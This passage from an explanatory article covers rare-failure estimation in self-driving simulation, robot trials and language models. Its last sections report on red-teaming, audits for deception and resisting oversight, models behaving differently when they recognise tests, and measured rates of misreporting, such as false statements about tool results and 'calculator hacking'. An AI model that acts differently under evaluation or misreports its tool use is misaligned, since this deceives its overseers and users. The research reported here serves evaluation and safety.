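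Learned world models replace more of the simulator. A world model is a neural network that generates what a car's sensors would record next, given what the car does. Waymo (2026) adapted Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, to produce matching camera images and lidar data. Genie 3 learned from a huge collection of videos, so it can depict things that Waymo's fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, move other road users, or send the car down a different route from the one it took. The system can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded there.

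Replay methods that reconstruct a scene from recordings break down when the simulated car goes somewhere the cameras never saw. A world model fills in the gap with something plausible, which may not be what was there. Waymo's announcement shows many examples but doesn't measure how closely the generated data match real sensor data.

Choosing a scene by writing a prompt is a form of search. It can reveal that a car mishandles an elephant, but it provides no *p* or *q* from which to calculate a weight. Being able to simulate a danger also doesn't mean that the car can handle it. Waymo's examples in February 2026 included a flooded suburban street, and two months later a real flooded road exposed the defect behind its recall.

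### When the assumed traffic is wrong

The main objection to all these estimates is that they measure crash rates on simulated roads, which may differ from real ones. Importance sampling corrects for the engineer's choice of *q* but takes *p* as given. If violent braking happens on one real trip in 5,000 and the simulator assumes one in 10,000, the estimated rate of braking crashes will be half the true rate. Running more simulated trips will narrow the confidence interval but won't correct this error.

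Errors in *p* are likely to be largest for rare, extreme events, which matter most. Recordings of ordinary traffic contain very little extreme braking, so engineers fit a curve to the common events and extend it to the rare ones. Under a bell curve, braking at least five standard deviations harder than average has a probability of about one in 3.5 million. Under a heavier-tailed curve with the same average and spread (Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom), the probability is about one in 620. The choice of curve therefore changes the estimate by a factor of more than 5,000, which is larger than the speed-up in Feng and colleagues' highway experiment.

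Other road users also respond to the car. A driver behind a robotaxi may follow more closely or overtake in annoyance, and recordings of human drivers among other human drivers do not show how often this happens. If the car brakes for a pedestrian and a truck then hits it from behind, Waymo's collision-avoidance tests leave out the rear-end collision, because estimating it would require a model of how the truck driver behaves.

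The objection is weaker when a company compares two versions of its software on the same simulated roads. If the simulator includes half as much violent braking as real roads do, it will underestimate both versions' braking crashes by the same factor, and the better version will usually still rank higher. This is one reason Waymo gives for using a fixed set of scenarios, since an adaptive search would test each release on different ones. The advantage disappears if the simulator's error favours one version, for instance by making sensor data cleaner than they would be in real rain.

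### Checking a simulator against the road

Waymo checks its simulator by repeating part of the test with a real car. Before each launch, it reproduces about 70 of the scenarios on a track, running the same software and using soft dummies that the car can hit safely. To pass, the simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track does. In most runs, the simulated car must also be level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment, which would mean that it brakes no earlier.

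Kusano and colleagues report that the simulator was conservative by this standard. This may be partly because Waymo gives every software module its near-slowest running time, although all of them would rarely be that slow at once. The results were also stable. When the company ran the same software about ten times, the number of collisions in a group of scenarios usually varied by less than 1.5 percent of the number of scenarios in that group.

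These checks are useful but narrow. Only crashes with dummies are safe to stage, so the checks cover collisions with pedestrians and cyclists but not between two cars at a junction, where the simulated Waymo crashed in Chandler. There were also only 70 scenarios. Even if all 70 had matched and were a random sample, up to about 4 percent of similar scenarios could still be mismatched, by the rule of three. A simulator can also produce the right total number of collisions while getting individual ones wrong.

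Waymo separately checked whether its scenarios covered what happens on real streets. It reviewed 419 simulated collisions that followed a test driver's decision to take over, all in situations that someone else had started. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of them, or 25 percent. Nearly half of those 106 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Waymo added the missing scenarios, but the fact that so many were missing after years of collecting them suggests that many more were still to be found.

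In the simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Waymo's software avoided most of the deaths. On real roads, its cars have since had about 95 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark. Both results favor the software over human drivers, but neither can confirm the size of the other, because the simulations cover fatal crashes in a single suburb and the road figure is a rate per mile across several cities.

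As a stricter check, a company could use its simulator to predict how often its cars will brake hard or touch something in a new city, publish the prediction before they start driving there, and then compare it with the first few hundred thousand miles. These events are common enough that the comparison could be made within weeks. A good match would show that the simulator handles ordinary traffic well, but not that the curve it uses for the rarest events is correct.

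## Trials of robots in laboratories and simulators

Few robot developers can check a simulator against anything close to hundreds of thousands of miles of use. They usually test a learned policy by having a robot attempt a task repeatedly while a person scores each attempt as a success or a failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual number of attempts at 10 to 60. Physical trials are slow because someone has to put everything back after each one. They are also easy to bias. A new policy may look better than it is if the mug happens to be closer to the gripper during its trials, or if the scorer knows which policy is new.

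### Fifty runs of each policy

Researchers at Toyota Research Institute, the carmaker's laboratory, took unusual care over these problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025) describes their tests on robots with two arms mounted at a table. A large behaviour model is one neural network that learns many tasks from recorded demonstrations, in this case about 1,700 hours of them. The researchers compared the model, before and after fine-tuning (extra training on one task), with a policy trained only on that task.

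Before each run, the operator saw the live camera image laid over a picture of the intended scene and moved the objects until the two matched. The operator ran every policy once from that scene, in random order and without knowing which policy was running, before setting up the next scene. Each policy had 50 real runs per task and condition, and about 200 simulated ones. The study covers 1,800 real runs and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

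The table shows two of the simpler tasks, moving a kiwi to the centre of the tabletop and turning a mug upright. The 95 percent intervals are Wilson intervals based on the number of successes in 50 runs.

| Task | Policy | Real success | 95% interval | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiwi | Single-task | 44% | 31–58% | 13.5% |
| Kiwi | Large model | 20% | 11–33% | 2% |
| Kiwi | Large model, fine-tuned | 82% | 69–90% | 9% |
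| Mug | Single-task | 84% | 71–92% | 37.5% |
| Mug | Large model | 56% | 42–69% | 48.5% |
| Mug | Large model, fine-tuned | 88% | 76–94% | 46.5% |

On the kiwi task, fine-tuning the large model clearly beat single-task training. The difference on the mug task, 88 versus 84 percent, could easily be due to chance. The researchers would have needed about 1,200 runs of each policy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small. Barreiros and colleagues warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise, because their samples are even smaller.

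The researchers also altered the lighting, surface textures and camera positions in simulation. On the real robots, they introduced unfamiliar mugs and clutter, or moved the task to a robot station that the task's training data did not cover. Success fell on most tasks, but the fine-tuned model performed better than the single-task policy under these changes. It beat that policy on 3 of 16 simulated tasks in normal conditions and on 10 of 16 in changed ones. However, the team had first tried changes informally and left out those that made the robot fail from most starting scenes, because such changes reveal little about which policy is better. The results therefore probably understate how badly an unfamiliar room can affect a robot.

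### What 50 clean runs leave open

If a robot completes 50 runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is still about 6 percent, by the rule of three. At that rate, a robot that did the task 20 times a day would fail more than once a day on average.

Even pooled, the tasks provide too little data to rule out rare severe injuries. If none of Toyota's 1,800 real runs had injured anyone, the upper bound on the injury rate would be one in 600 runs. The longest task, coring and slicing an apple, took up to three minutes. Even if every run had lasted that long, the total would be 90 hours, compared with the 3 million needed to rule out a rate of one severe injury per million hours.

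The study's design is also unsuited to measuring rare failures, though it suits comparing policies. Barreiros and colleagues made their tasks hard enough that policies would succeed about half the time, because differences between policies show up best at that rate. A safety test needs a great many runs of something that almost never goes wrong. Scoring errors also matter more in such a test. When a second group of people rechecked about a quarter of the real runs, they disagreed with the recorded success or failure 2.3 percent of the time. That hardly affects a comparison between 44 and 82 percent, but a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs would be lost among about 23 disputed scores.

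The scores measure whether the robot did the job. Operators were told to end a run if the robot succeeded, got stuck or behaved dangerously, but the study reports only success and the share of steps completed. Readers therefore can't tell from these figures whether a failed run ended because the robot froze or because it was swinging a knife.

### Tests that stop early

An ordinary statistical test requires researchers to fix the number of runs in advance and analyse them once. If they see no clear winner after 20 runs and add 20 more, they raise the risk of finding a false one. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) calls this p-hacking and presents a sequential test that lets researchers check the results after every run without raising that risk. The test needed up to 32 percent fewer runs than earlier sequential tests.

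The newer method from Snyder and colleagues works like a gambler's bankroll, which starts at 1. After each pair of runs, one with the old policy and one with the new,

bankroll = previous bankroll × (1 + stake × (new policy's score − old policy's score))

With a stake of 0.5, the bankroll grows by half when only the new policy succeeds, halves when only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. If the policies are equally good, wins and losses are equally likely and the bankroll does not grow on average. Its chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so the researchers can stop as soon as it does and declare the new policy better, with no more than a 5 percent risk of a false positive. Eight wins without a loss are enough, because 1.5⁸ is 25.6. The actual method also adjusts the stake as results come in.

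Scores can be anything from 0 to 1, so a robot that does nine-tenths of a task gets more credit than one that never moves. On data from more than 4,500 real and 2,000 simulated runs, Snyder and colleagues' method needed up to 70 percent fewer runs than a fixed-size test. *AnyRank* (2026) extends sequential testing to ranking several policies. This is harder because eight policies make 28 pairs, and correcting for so many comparisons lowers the chance of detecting a real difference in each one.

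Stopping early saves few runs when the outcome is rare. The stake cannot exceed 1, so a win can at most double the bankroll, and reaching a bankroll of 20 takes at least five wins. If the old policy injures someone in one run out of 10,000 and the new one never does, five wins would take about 50,000 pairs of runs. A graded score would help more. For example, engineers could put a dummy hand on the table and record how close the gripper came to it in every run, which would give them information even from runs in which nothing went wrong.

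### Adding simulated runs to real ones

Engineers can also get a more precise estimate from a few real runs by measuring a simulator's error and correcting for it. Suppose a simulated robot succeeds in 60 percent of 10,000 runs. Engineers recreate 50 of those scenes in reality, and the real robot succeeds in 35 of them, while the simulated one succeeded in 31. The simulator's success rate is therefore 8 points too low on those scenes, and the corrected estimate is 68 percent. If the two robots' results differed in only six scenes, the standard error of this estimate is about 4.8 points, compared with 6.5 for the 50 real runs alone. Matching that precision without the simulator would take about 90 real runs.

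The saving depends on simulated and real runs tending to succeed in the same scenes. Toyota's kiwi results show how widely the two can differ. In simulation, the fine-tuned model did slightly worse than the single-task policy, by a margin that chance could explain, but on the real robot it did almost twice as well. The difference arose partly because simulated runs had a strict time limit, while operators let the real robot try again. With the same limit, the fine-tuned model's real success rate would still have been 70 percent, against 9 percent in simulation. The simulated robot often did the wrong task or sat still at the start, and the real one almost never sat still at the start.

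The correction is the weak point for rare injuries because it comes from only 50 real runs, which may all miss a kind of accident that the simulator cannot produce.

### Robots in generated video

Building a simulator for household robots is laborious because someone has to model every cloth, cable and half-full glass. Google DeepMind instead adapted its video generator, Veo 2, into a world model, as described in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025). The policy plans the robot's next movements from real images taken by its four cameras, the video model generates what the cameras would then see, and the policy plans again from those generated images. This goes on for eight seconds, and a person scores the resulting video.

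The researchers compared the videos with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of the policy on five tasks. Their 80 combinations of scene and instruction included reworded requests, spelling mistakes and requests in Spanish. The video model ranked the eight versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved.

They then used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object that the robot had to pick up, and rebuilt the edited scenes in the laboratory. For the strongest policy, the video model correctly predicted that the toys would affect its success least and the unfamiliar object most. Across these changes, the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. Correlation measures whether the rates rise and fall together, so it would be perfect even if the model predicted exactly half of every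 true rate. Four kinds of change also provide few points for calculating a correlation.

A second measure, mean maximum rank violation, assesses only the order in which the model ranked the conditions. For each condition, it takes the largest real difference in success rate from any other condition that the model ranked the wrong way round with it, then averages these differences. The average was 0.06, or 6 percentage points, so the conditions the model misranked had fairly similar success rates.

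The videos also showed the policy reaching for a banana, which had appeared in its training data, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl. An unfamiliar object can therefore lead a robot to skillfully perform the wrong action, which is more dangerous than a failed grasp if the familiar object nearby is a knife.

Choromanski and colleagues then searched for dangerous behaviour. A language model helped select scenes that combined a hazard with an ambiguous request, such as "pick up the bottle" when one of several bottles was unsafe. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot touched a person's hand with its gripper. When told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors. Both happened again when the researchers staged the scenes with real props.

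This search, like any adversarial search, doesn't give a failure rate. The video model also handles contact with small objects poorly, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in its videos. A video can show that a gripper reaches a hand, but not how hard it presses. The low predicted success rate doesn't make the test cautious about safety, because a simulated arm that fumbles on its way to the block may never reach the hand beside it, and the simulation would then miss a collision that a real arm could cause.

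### Recognising a dangerous request

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether a model can recognise such hazards. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the original questions, which use text and images. The score in *Gemini Robotics* (2025) is the share of answers that agree with human judgements of what is safe. The developers also gave models "constitutions", or written rules of conduct, and found that amending these rules automatically could improve agreement.

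*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) describes ASIMOV-2.0, which has three parts. One uses text scenarios based on injury reports from a source that collects about 500,000 a year. A typical question in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) is which injury is most likely in a given scenario. Another uses images to test whether a model can follow physical safety instructions, and the third uses generated videos of events that lead to injuries. The developers also drew on international safety standards for robots.

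Injury reports are a good way to find dangers that an engineer might not think of. But they mostly describe how people hurt themselves, and a robot may make mistakes that no person would. A single accuracy figure also combines missed hazards with needless objections. If half of 1,000 questions describe something dangerous, a model with 95 percent accuracy could have missed anywhere from none to 50 of the dangers.

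The larger problem is that a model may correctly answer that closing a laptop on scissors will crack the screen, while the policy that controls the arm closes the lid anyway. Choromanski and colleagues similarly argue that such question-answering benchmarks are not interactive and cannot test how one action changes the danger of the next. A good score is probably necessary for a robot that takes spoken orders in a kitchen, but the laptop test comes closer to measuring whether the robot acts safely.

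### Alarms while the robot works

Since no test will find every failure beforehand, researchers are also building detectors that raise an alarm during a run. Most of the recent ones monitor vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The detector in *SAFECAST* (2026) computes a risk score from the policy's internal activity at each step and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

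Engineers usually set that threshold by conformal prediction. They record successful runs, see how high the scores go, and choose a threshold that at most a given share of new successful runs should cross. *FailureSpot* (2026) lets the threshold vary over the run, because some moments of a normal task look riskier than others. With a limit of 5 percent, up to one successful run in 20 would set off a false alarm, or up to ten a day for a robot that completes 200 tasks a day. A limit of 0.1 percent would allow far fewer false alarms, but it takes at least 999 successful runs to calibrate, because with fewer, the only threshold sure to meet the limit is one that no score can reach.

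This method limits false alarms but not misses. The miss rate depends on the threshold and on how different a failure looks from a success. *FailureSpot* and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) both report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of normal behaviour not flagged. A balanced accuracy of 80 percent could describe a detector that misses 35 percent of failures and flags 5 percent of normal behaviour, or one with those rates reversed. Someone standing beside the robot would prefer the second detector because it misses fewer failures, but the robot's owner might soon switch it off because of the false alarms.

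The limit on false alarms also holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* found that scores on successful runs looked similar for familiar and unfamiliar tasks. That is encouraging about false alarms, but it doesn't show how many failures a detector would miss. Identifying the type of failure is harder than detecting that one has occurred. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a detector on a real robot identified the type correctly in 54 to 57 percent of familiar cases, depending on how the researchers labelled the training data. In unfamiliar cases it was right 13 to 22 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The right fallback depends on the type of failure, because a robot that is losing its grip on a pan should hold tighter, while one that has caught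 someone's finger should let go.

An alarm must also come early enough. Toyota's policy carried out 0.8 seconds of movement before computing a new plan, and a detector that relied on the policy's internal activity would receive no new data during that time. Collision sensors that work separately from the policy could react sooner.

Even a fast detector may miss contact with a person, because these detectors are trained on runs that failed at the task. The gripper that touched a person's hand was moving towards the right block, and if it had picked the block up, the run could have counted as a success. Training a detector to recognise that kind of failure would require recordings of robots hitting people, or at least dummies, labelled for contact as well as for success at the task.

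## Measuring how often a language model misbehaves

A language model is much easier to test than a robot, because nobody has to put the mug back between trials. Software can send one query ten thousand times, or a million different queries once each, and a second model can judge the answers. These two tests measure different things. Repeating one query measures its elicitation probability, the chance that this exact text gets a bad answer. A company also needs to know how often bad answers arise across everything its users send. That overall rate is an average of the elicitation probabilities, with each query counted as often as people send it:

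overall failure rate = sum over all queries of (share of use × elicitation probability)

Repeating harmful requests in a laboratory can supply the elicitation probabilities but says nothing about the shares of use.

### One query, many answers

Angell and colleagues repeated 313 harmful requests 10,000 times each and found failures that a single answer had missed. Which model looked safer also changed with the number of answers. With few answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba. After 1,000 answers per request, the order had reversed.

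Such a test takes more than three million answers per model. To reduce that number, the researchers used importance sampling, with a less safe version of the model serving the same purpose as dangerous traffic in a driving simulator. They ran the model on safe and unsafe examples, averaged its internal activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) for each set, and took the difference between the averages. Harmful answers become more common when a multiple of that difference is added to the activations as the model writes, a technique called steering that needs no retraining.

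Each harmful answer from the steered model then counts as *p*/*q* harmful answers, where *p* is the answer's probability under the original model and *q* is its probability under the steered model. Researchers can calculate both exactly by multiplying the probabilities that each model computes for the answer's tokens. Engineers who simulate traffic, by contrast, must estimate how often a driver ahead brakes violently.

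In the experiments, this took 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling. However, an answer can be hundreds of tokens long, and small differences in the probability of each token multiply. If steering makes each of 200 tokens 5 percent more likely, the whole answer becomes 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, times more likely. Weights can therefore vary enormously, and a few answers can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues limited this variation by blending the two models' probabilities and by steering only the start of an answer. The original model writes the remaining tokens, which leave the weight unchanged.

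With 500 steered answers, the researchers could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. They checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers, but left out every request for which none of those answers was harmful. For Microsoft's Phi-4, this excluded nearly three-quarters of the requests. The experiment could not confirm the method's much lower estimates, such as five in a trillion for Phi-4 on one request.

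Errors by the automatic judge can also inflate the estimate. The original model refuses more often than the steered one, so a typical refusal has a weight above one. If the judge mislabels one such refusal among 500 answers as harmful, the estimate rises by at least 1/500, which is 20 times a true rate of one in 10,000. The experiments covered only small open models answering single questions without a separate reasoning stage. Steering requires access to a model's weights, so OpenAI could use the method on ChatGPT but an outside researcher could not.

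Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use a less safe version of the model, but they extrapolate from it. They mix the two models' scores for each possible next token, starting with mostly the less safe model's and gradually increasing the original's share. In their tests, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as that share rose. If the mixture complies 10 percent of the time when the original's share is 60 percent, 1 percent at 70 percent and 0.1 percent at 80 percent, the line predicts a rate of one in 100,000 for the original alone.

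They claim their method is up to 30 times more efficient than ordinary sampling on one model with 4 billion parameters. However, they scored it on how well it separated prompts that produced at least one harmful answer in 100,000 from those that produced none. An estimator that made every rate ten times too high would get the same score. The straight line is also only an observation, and they warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

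Researchers can study even rarer outputs with methods from physics. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used 8 million generations to study outputs that they estimate occur once in a hundred trillion. At a billion answers a day, one such output would appear about every 274 years, so nobody can check the estimate by counting. According to Angell and colleagues, the experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple children's stories. These experiments demonstrate the technique but provide no evidence about dangerous answers.

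### The same request in other words

An elicitation probability applies only to the exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a model from xAI, rewrite 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19 percent chance when given one paraphrase of that request.

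That paraphrase was the worst of 25, so it exaggerates the effect of a typical rewording. But a popular chatbot will receive far more than 25 versions of a common request, and its failures will come mainly from the worst of them. If 24 wordings each fail once in a million times and the other fails 19 percent of the time, the average over all 25 is 0.76 percent, nearly all of it from one sentence. A tester who repeated any of the other 24 wordings 10,000 times would probably see nothing. (Predicting the worst of many untested queries requires extrapolation, which comes in the next section.)

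### Rare outputs over many inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, began the work on estimating the probability of rare failures over a whole distribution of inputs. They called this problem low-probability estimation and studied it in three small models, with one, two and four layers. Each model always output its most probable next token, so only the input varied. The inputs were strings of tokens drawn at random from lists, such as English words or pieces of computer code. One particular token that the model hardly ever outputs stood in for a failure.

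The researchers ran about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind through each model to establish the true probabilities. They then picked target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, too few to expect ordinary sampling to produce a target token even once.

One group of methods used importance sampling, changing the inputs to make the target token more likely. The other group recorded the model's activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolated from them, so it did not need to find a failure. The more successful version split each recording into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 recordings into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would make the model choose the target token. This calculation assumes that the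 two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

Importance sampling gave more accurate estimates, but Wu and Hilton still argue for developing the alternative, because a search for inputs can fail even when the probability is easy to work out. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. It isn't feasible to find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the codes as random gives the right probability.

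Random word lists are very different from conversations, and a company could block a single dangerous token. The failures that matter involve long answers or a series of actions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces another estimator that works on activations, but it keeps the same single-token setting.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested complete answers to school mathematics problems. They turned each problem into a template with blanks for the names and numbers, and produced about 100,000 versions of it. Each model answered a version several times and failed it if the majority answer was wrong. The problems have an answer key, so the result does not depend on a judge's opinion.

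Most failures came from a few inputs. In one template, 86 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's errors occurred when the number of cups of water was 1, because the model then needlessly converted cups to teaspoons. In another, 82 percent of the errors made by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. These models are therefore closer to the imaginary model that always fails on a few queries than to the one that might fail at random on any query.

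That concentration makes sampling more efficient. Kim and colleagues used adaptive importance sampling, making the values that appeared in failures more common after each round. This took up to 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling. It also distinguished between models that an ordinary benchmark would score alike. On one template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and gpt-oss-20b were both more than 99.9 percent accurate, but their failure rates were 0.061 and 0.025 percent, respectively.

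Despite the paper's title, these rates are well short of "five nines", or 99.999 percent reliability. The researchers also left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to study, so the savings apply to those that failed more often. If the first rounds produce no failures, the method has no failures to concentrate on.

### Random prompts and runaway answers

Subset simulation avoids that problem if failures have milder versions. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied it to prompts with a system called RareTrap. They measured the length and repetitiveness of the answers. A runaway answer of 20,000 tokens wastes computing power but isn't harmful in the way that instructions for a poison are.

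Subset simulation makes small changes to a sample, which is easy with a car's speed but harder with words. RareTrap therefore starts with 200 random numbers. A fixed formula turns them into 40 points in the space that a small language model, the surrogate, uses to represent tokens. The nearest token to each point becomes part of the prompt. A small change to the numbers changes some of the tokens, and because the numbers are drawn from a bell curve, every prompt has a definite probability. The method uses only the tested model's answers, so it doesn't need access to the model's weights.

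For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 answers had at least 878 tokens. With variations on those prompts, the threshold for the longest tenth rose to 1,719 tokens and then to 8,118. In the last stage, about 335 of 1,000 answers reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of an answer that long is 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 answers. Ordinary sampling would be expected to find only one answer that long in the same number.

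Eshra and colleagues call their results "controlled reference measures", not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The prompts are generated from 200 numbers drawn from a bell curve, which is not how users choose prompts. When NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B was its own surrogate, 54.5 percent of prompts led to a runaway answer, compared with 0.93 percent when the surrogate was the small model Qwen3-0.6B. The two figures are equally valid because each surrogate produces a different population of prompts.

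Researchers can compare models, or two versions of one model, by keeping the surrogate fixed. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the chance of a runaway answer ranged from less than 1 percent for several models to 100 percent for Phi-4-reasoning. Eshra and colleagues compared some of their estimates with direct sampling and found good agreement, but they do not claim that the method is accurate for much rarer events.

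Extending the method to harmful content would require a score that rises gradually as an answer becomes more dangerous. Length increases gradually, but the judge that Angell and colleagues used has only five possible scores. Many refusals would get the lowest score, so subset simulation would have no way to choose the most promising prompts.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI tests unreleased models on conversations that people have already had, instead of inventing a population of prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes the method, which the company calls Deployment Simulation. The software removes identifying details from a past conversation, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. A judging model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.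 The share of replies that show each kind is the forecast of how often it will occur after release.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They used about 700,000 of these, from the weeks after GPT-5.4's release, to measure the real rates, so they did not replay the full set. They revised their GPT-5.4 forecasts after the release but before anyone looked at those rates. Their forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

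According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, including the worst one. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer.

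| Cases per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| False statements about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecasts were best at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, rates of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, did so in seven.

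The simulation did less well against a much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model. The simulation was closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its overall score was no better. Among behaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it was closer for eight of the 11. A company cannot know before release which behaviours will change that much, so it cannot easily tell when to prefer the simulation.

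Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. A retrospective test showed that an automated search of the simulated replies would have revealed it before release, without anyone having to think of it in advance. The method also made its largest error on this behaviour. It forecast a sharp fall for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 21 times higher than the forecast.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Large errors remained, so the main cause was differences between the simulated and real software rather than changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve the simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do next.

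Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. Letting an untested agent act on real files and websites could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. In a trial with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees, another language model imitated the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one only 11.6 percent of the time. After the imitator got the original records, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, that figure rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

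OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service that answers a billion messages a day would still produce 5,000 cases daily. The sample also left out business customers, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, and conversations with attached files. Since the method regenerates only one reply, it cannot show how a new model would influence a conversation over several months.

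### A public version

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with newer OpenAI models and compared the resulting rates of misbehavior with those in real use.

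The average error was roughly a factor of three, and 95 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of 11. This is accurate enough to distinguish a common fault from a very rare one, but often not to detect a doubling after an update. WildChat is old, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. A public collection of recent agent sessions would help, but it would be harder to publish because agents often handle private files.

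### What red-teaming adds

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing among a million replayed conversations. Red-teamers, who can be people or programs, search for such failures deliberately by trying prompts, keeping those that come closest to causing one, and varying them. One successful prompt proves that the failure is possible, and a varied set of them shows developers how many weaknesses they have to repair.

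Automated audits can also test a model in situations that past users never created. Anthropic's tool Petri generates artificial conversations of several turns to check for behaviour such as deception or resisting human oversight. These conversations can reveal failures that depend on how a model responds to its own earlier answers, which replaying a single reply would miss.

The share of red-team prompts that succeed does not measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, because it depends on how testers choose their prompts. If a tester finds one prompt that always works and submits 99 trivial variations of it, the success rate could be 100 percent. The rate could fall to almost zero for the same model if the tester instead discarded that prompt and looked for something new.

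Failure rates on OpenAI's set of difficult prompts are a poor match for the rates in real use. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 16.9 percent of the difficult prompts about violence, but prohibited violent content appeared in 13.7 of every 100,000 real replies. The first rate was about 1,200 times the second. For sexual content the ratio was about 60, so no single correction would convert one rate into the other. On extremism, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both passed every difficult prompt, but the rate in real use rose from 0.8 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 to 4.6 for GPT-5.4.

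Wu and Hilton point out that a red-teaming method can become importance sampling if researchers can calculate how likely each prompt was to arise in normal use and how likely the search was to produce it. Researchers usually can't calculate either probability for a jailbreak that someone wrote by hand.

### When a model recognises the test

All these measurements rely on a model behaving the same way in a test as it does with users. A model can sometimes detect signs of a test, such as an exam-style question, and answer differently because of them. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 replies when it detects no test and once in 100,000 when it does. If it recognises 99 percent of test prompts and mistakes 5 percent of real conversations for tests, testers will see about two failures per 100,000 replies, while users will see about 95.

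Williams and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.2 could recognise evaluations by showing it complete conversations and asking whether each was real or a test. It labelled as tests 5.4 percent of the real conversations, 5.1 percent of the simulated ones, and between 98.9 and 100 percent of those from conventional evaluations.

This measures what the model can detect when asked, not whether it thinks about tests unprompted, so the researchers also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before its answers. In a group of tests for scheming, or secretly working against the developer's intentions, 26.8 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned being evaluated, compared with 0.018 percent in real use. Mentions in the scheming tests were also more likely to affect what the model did.

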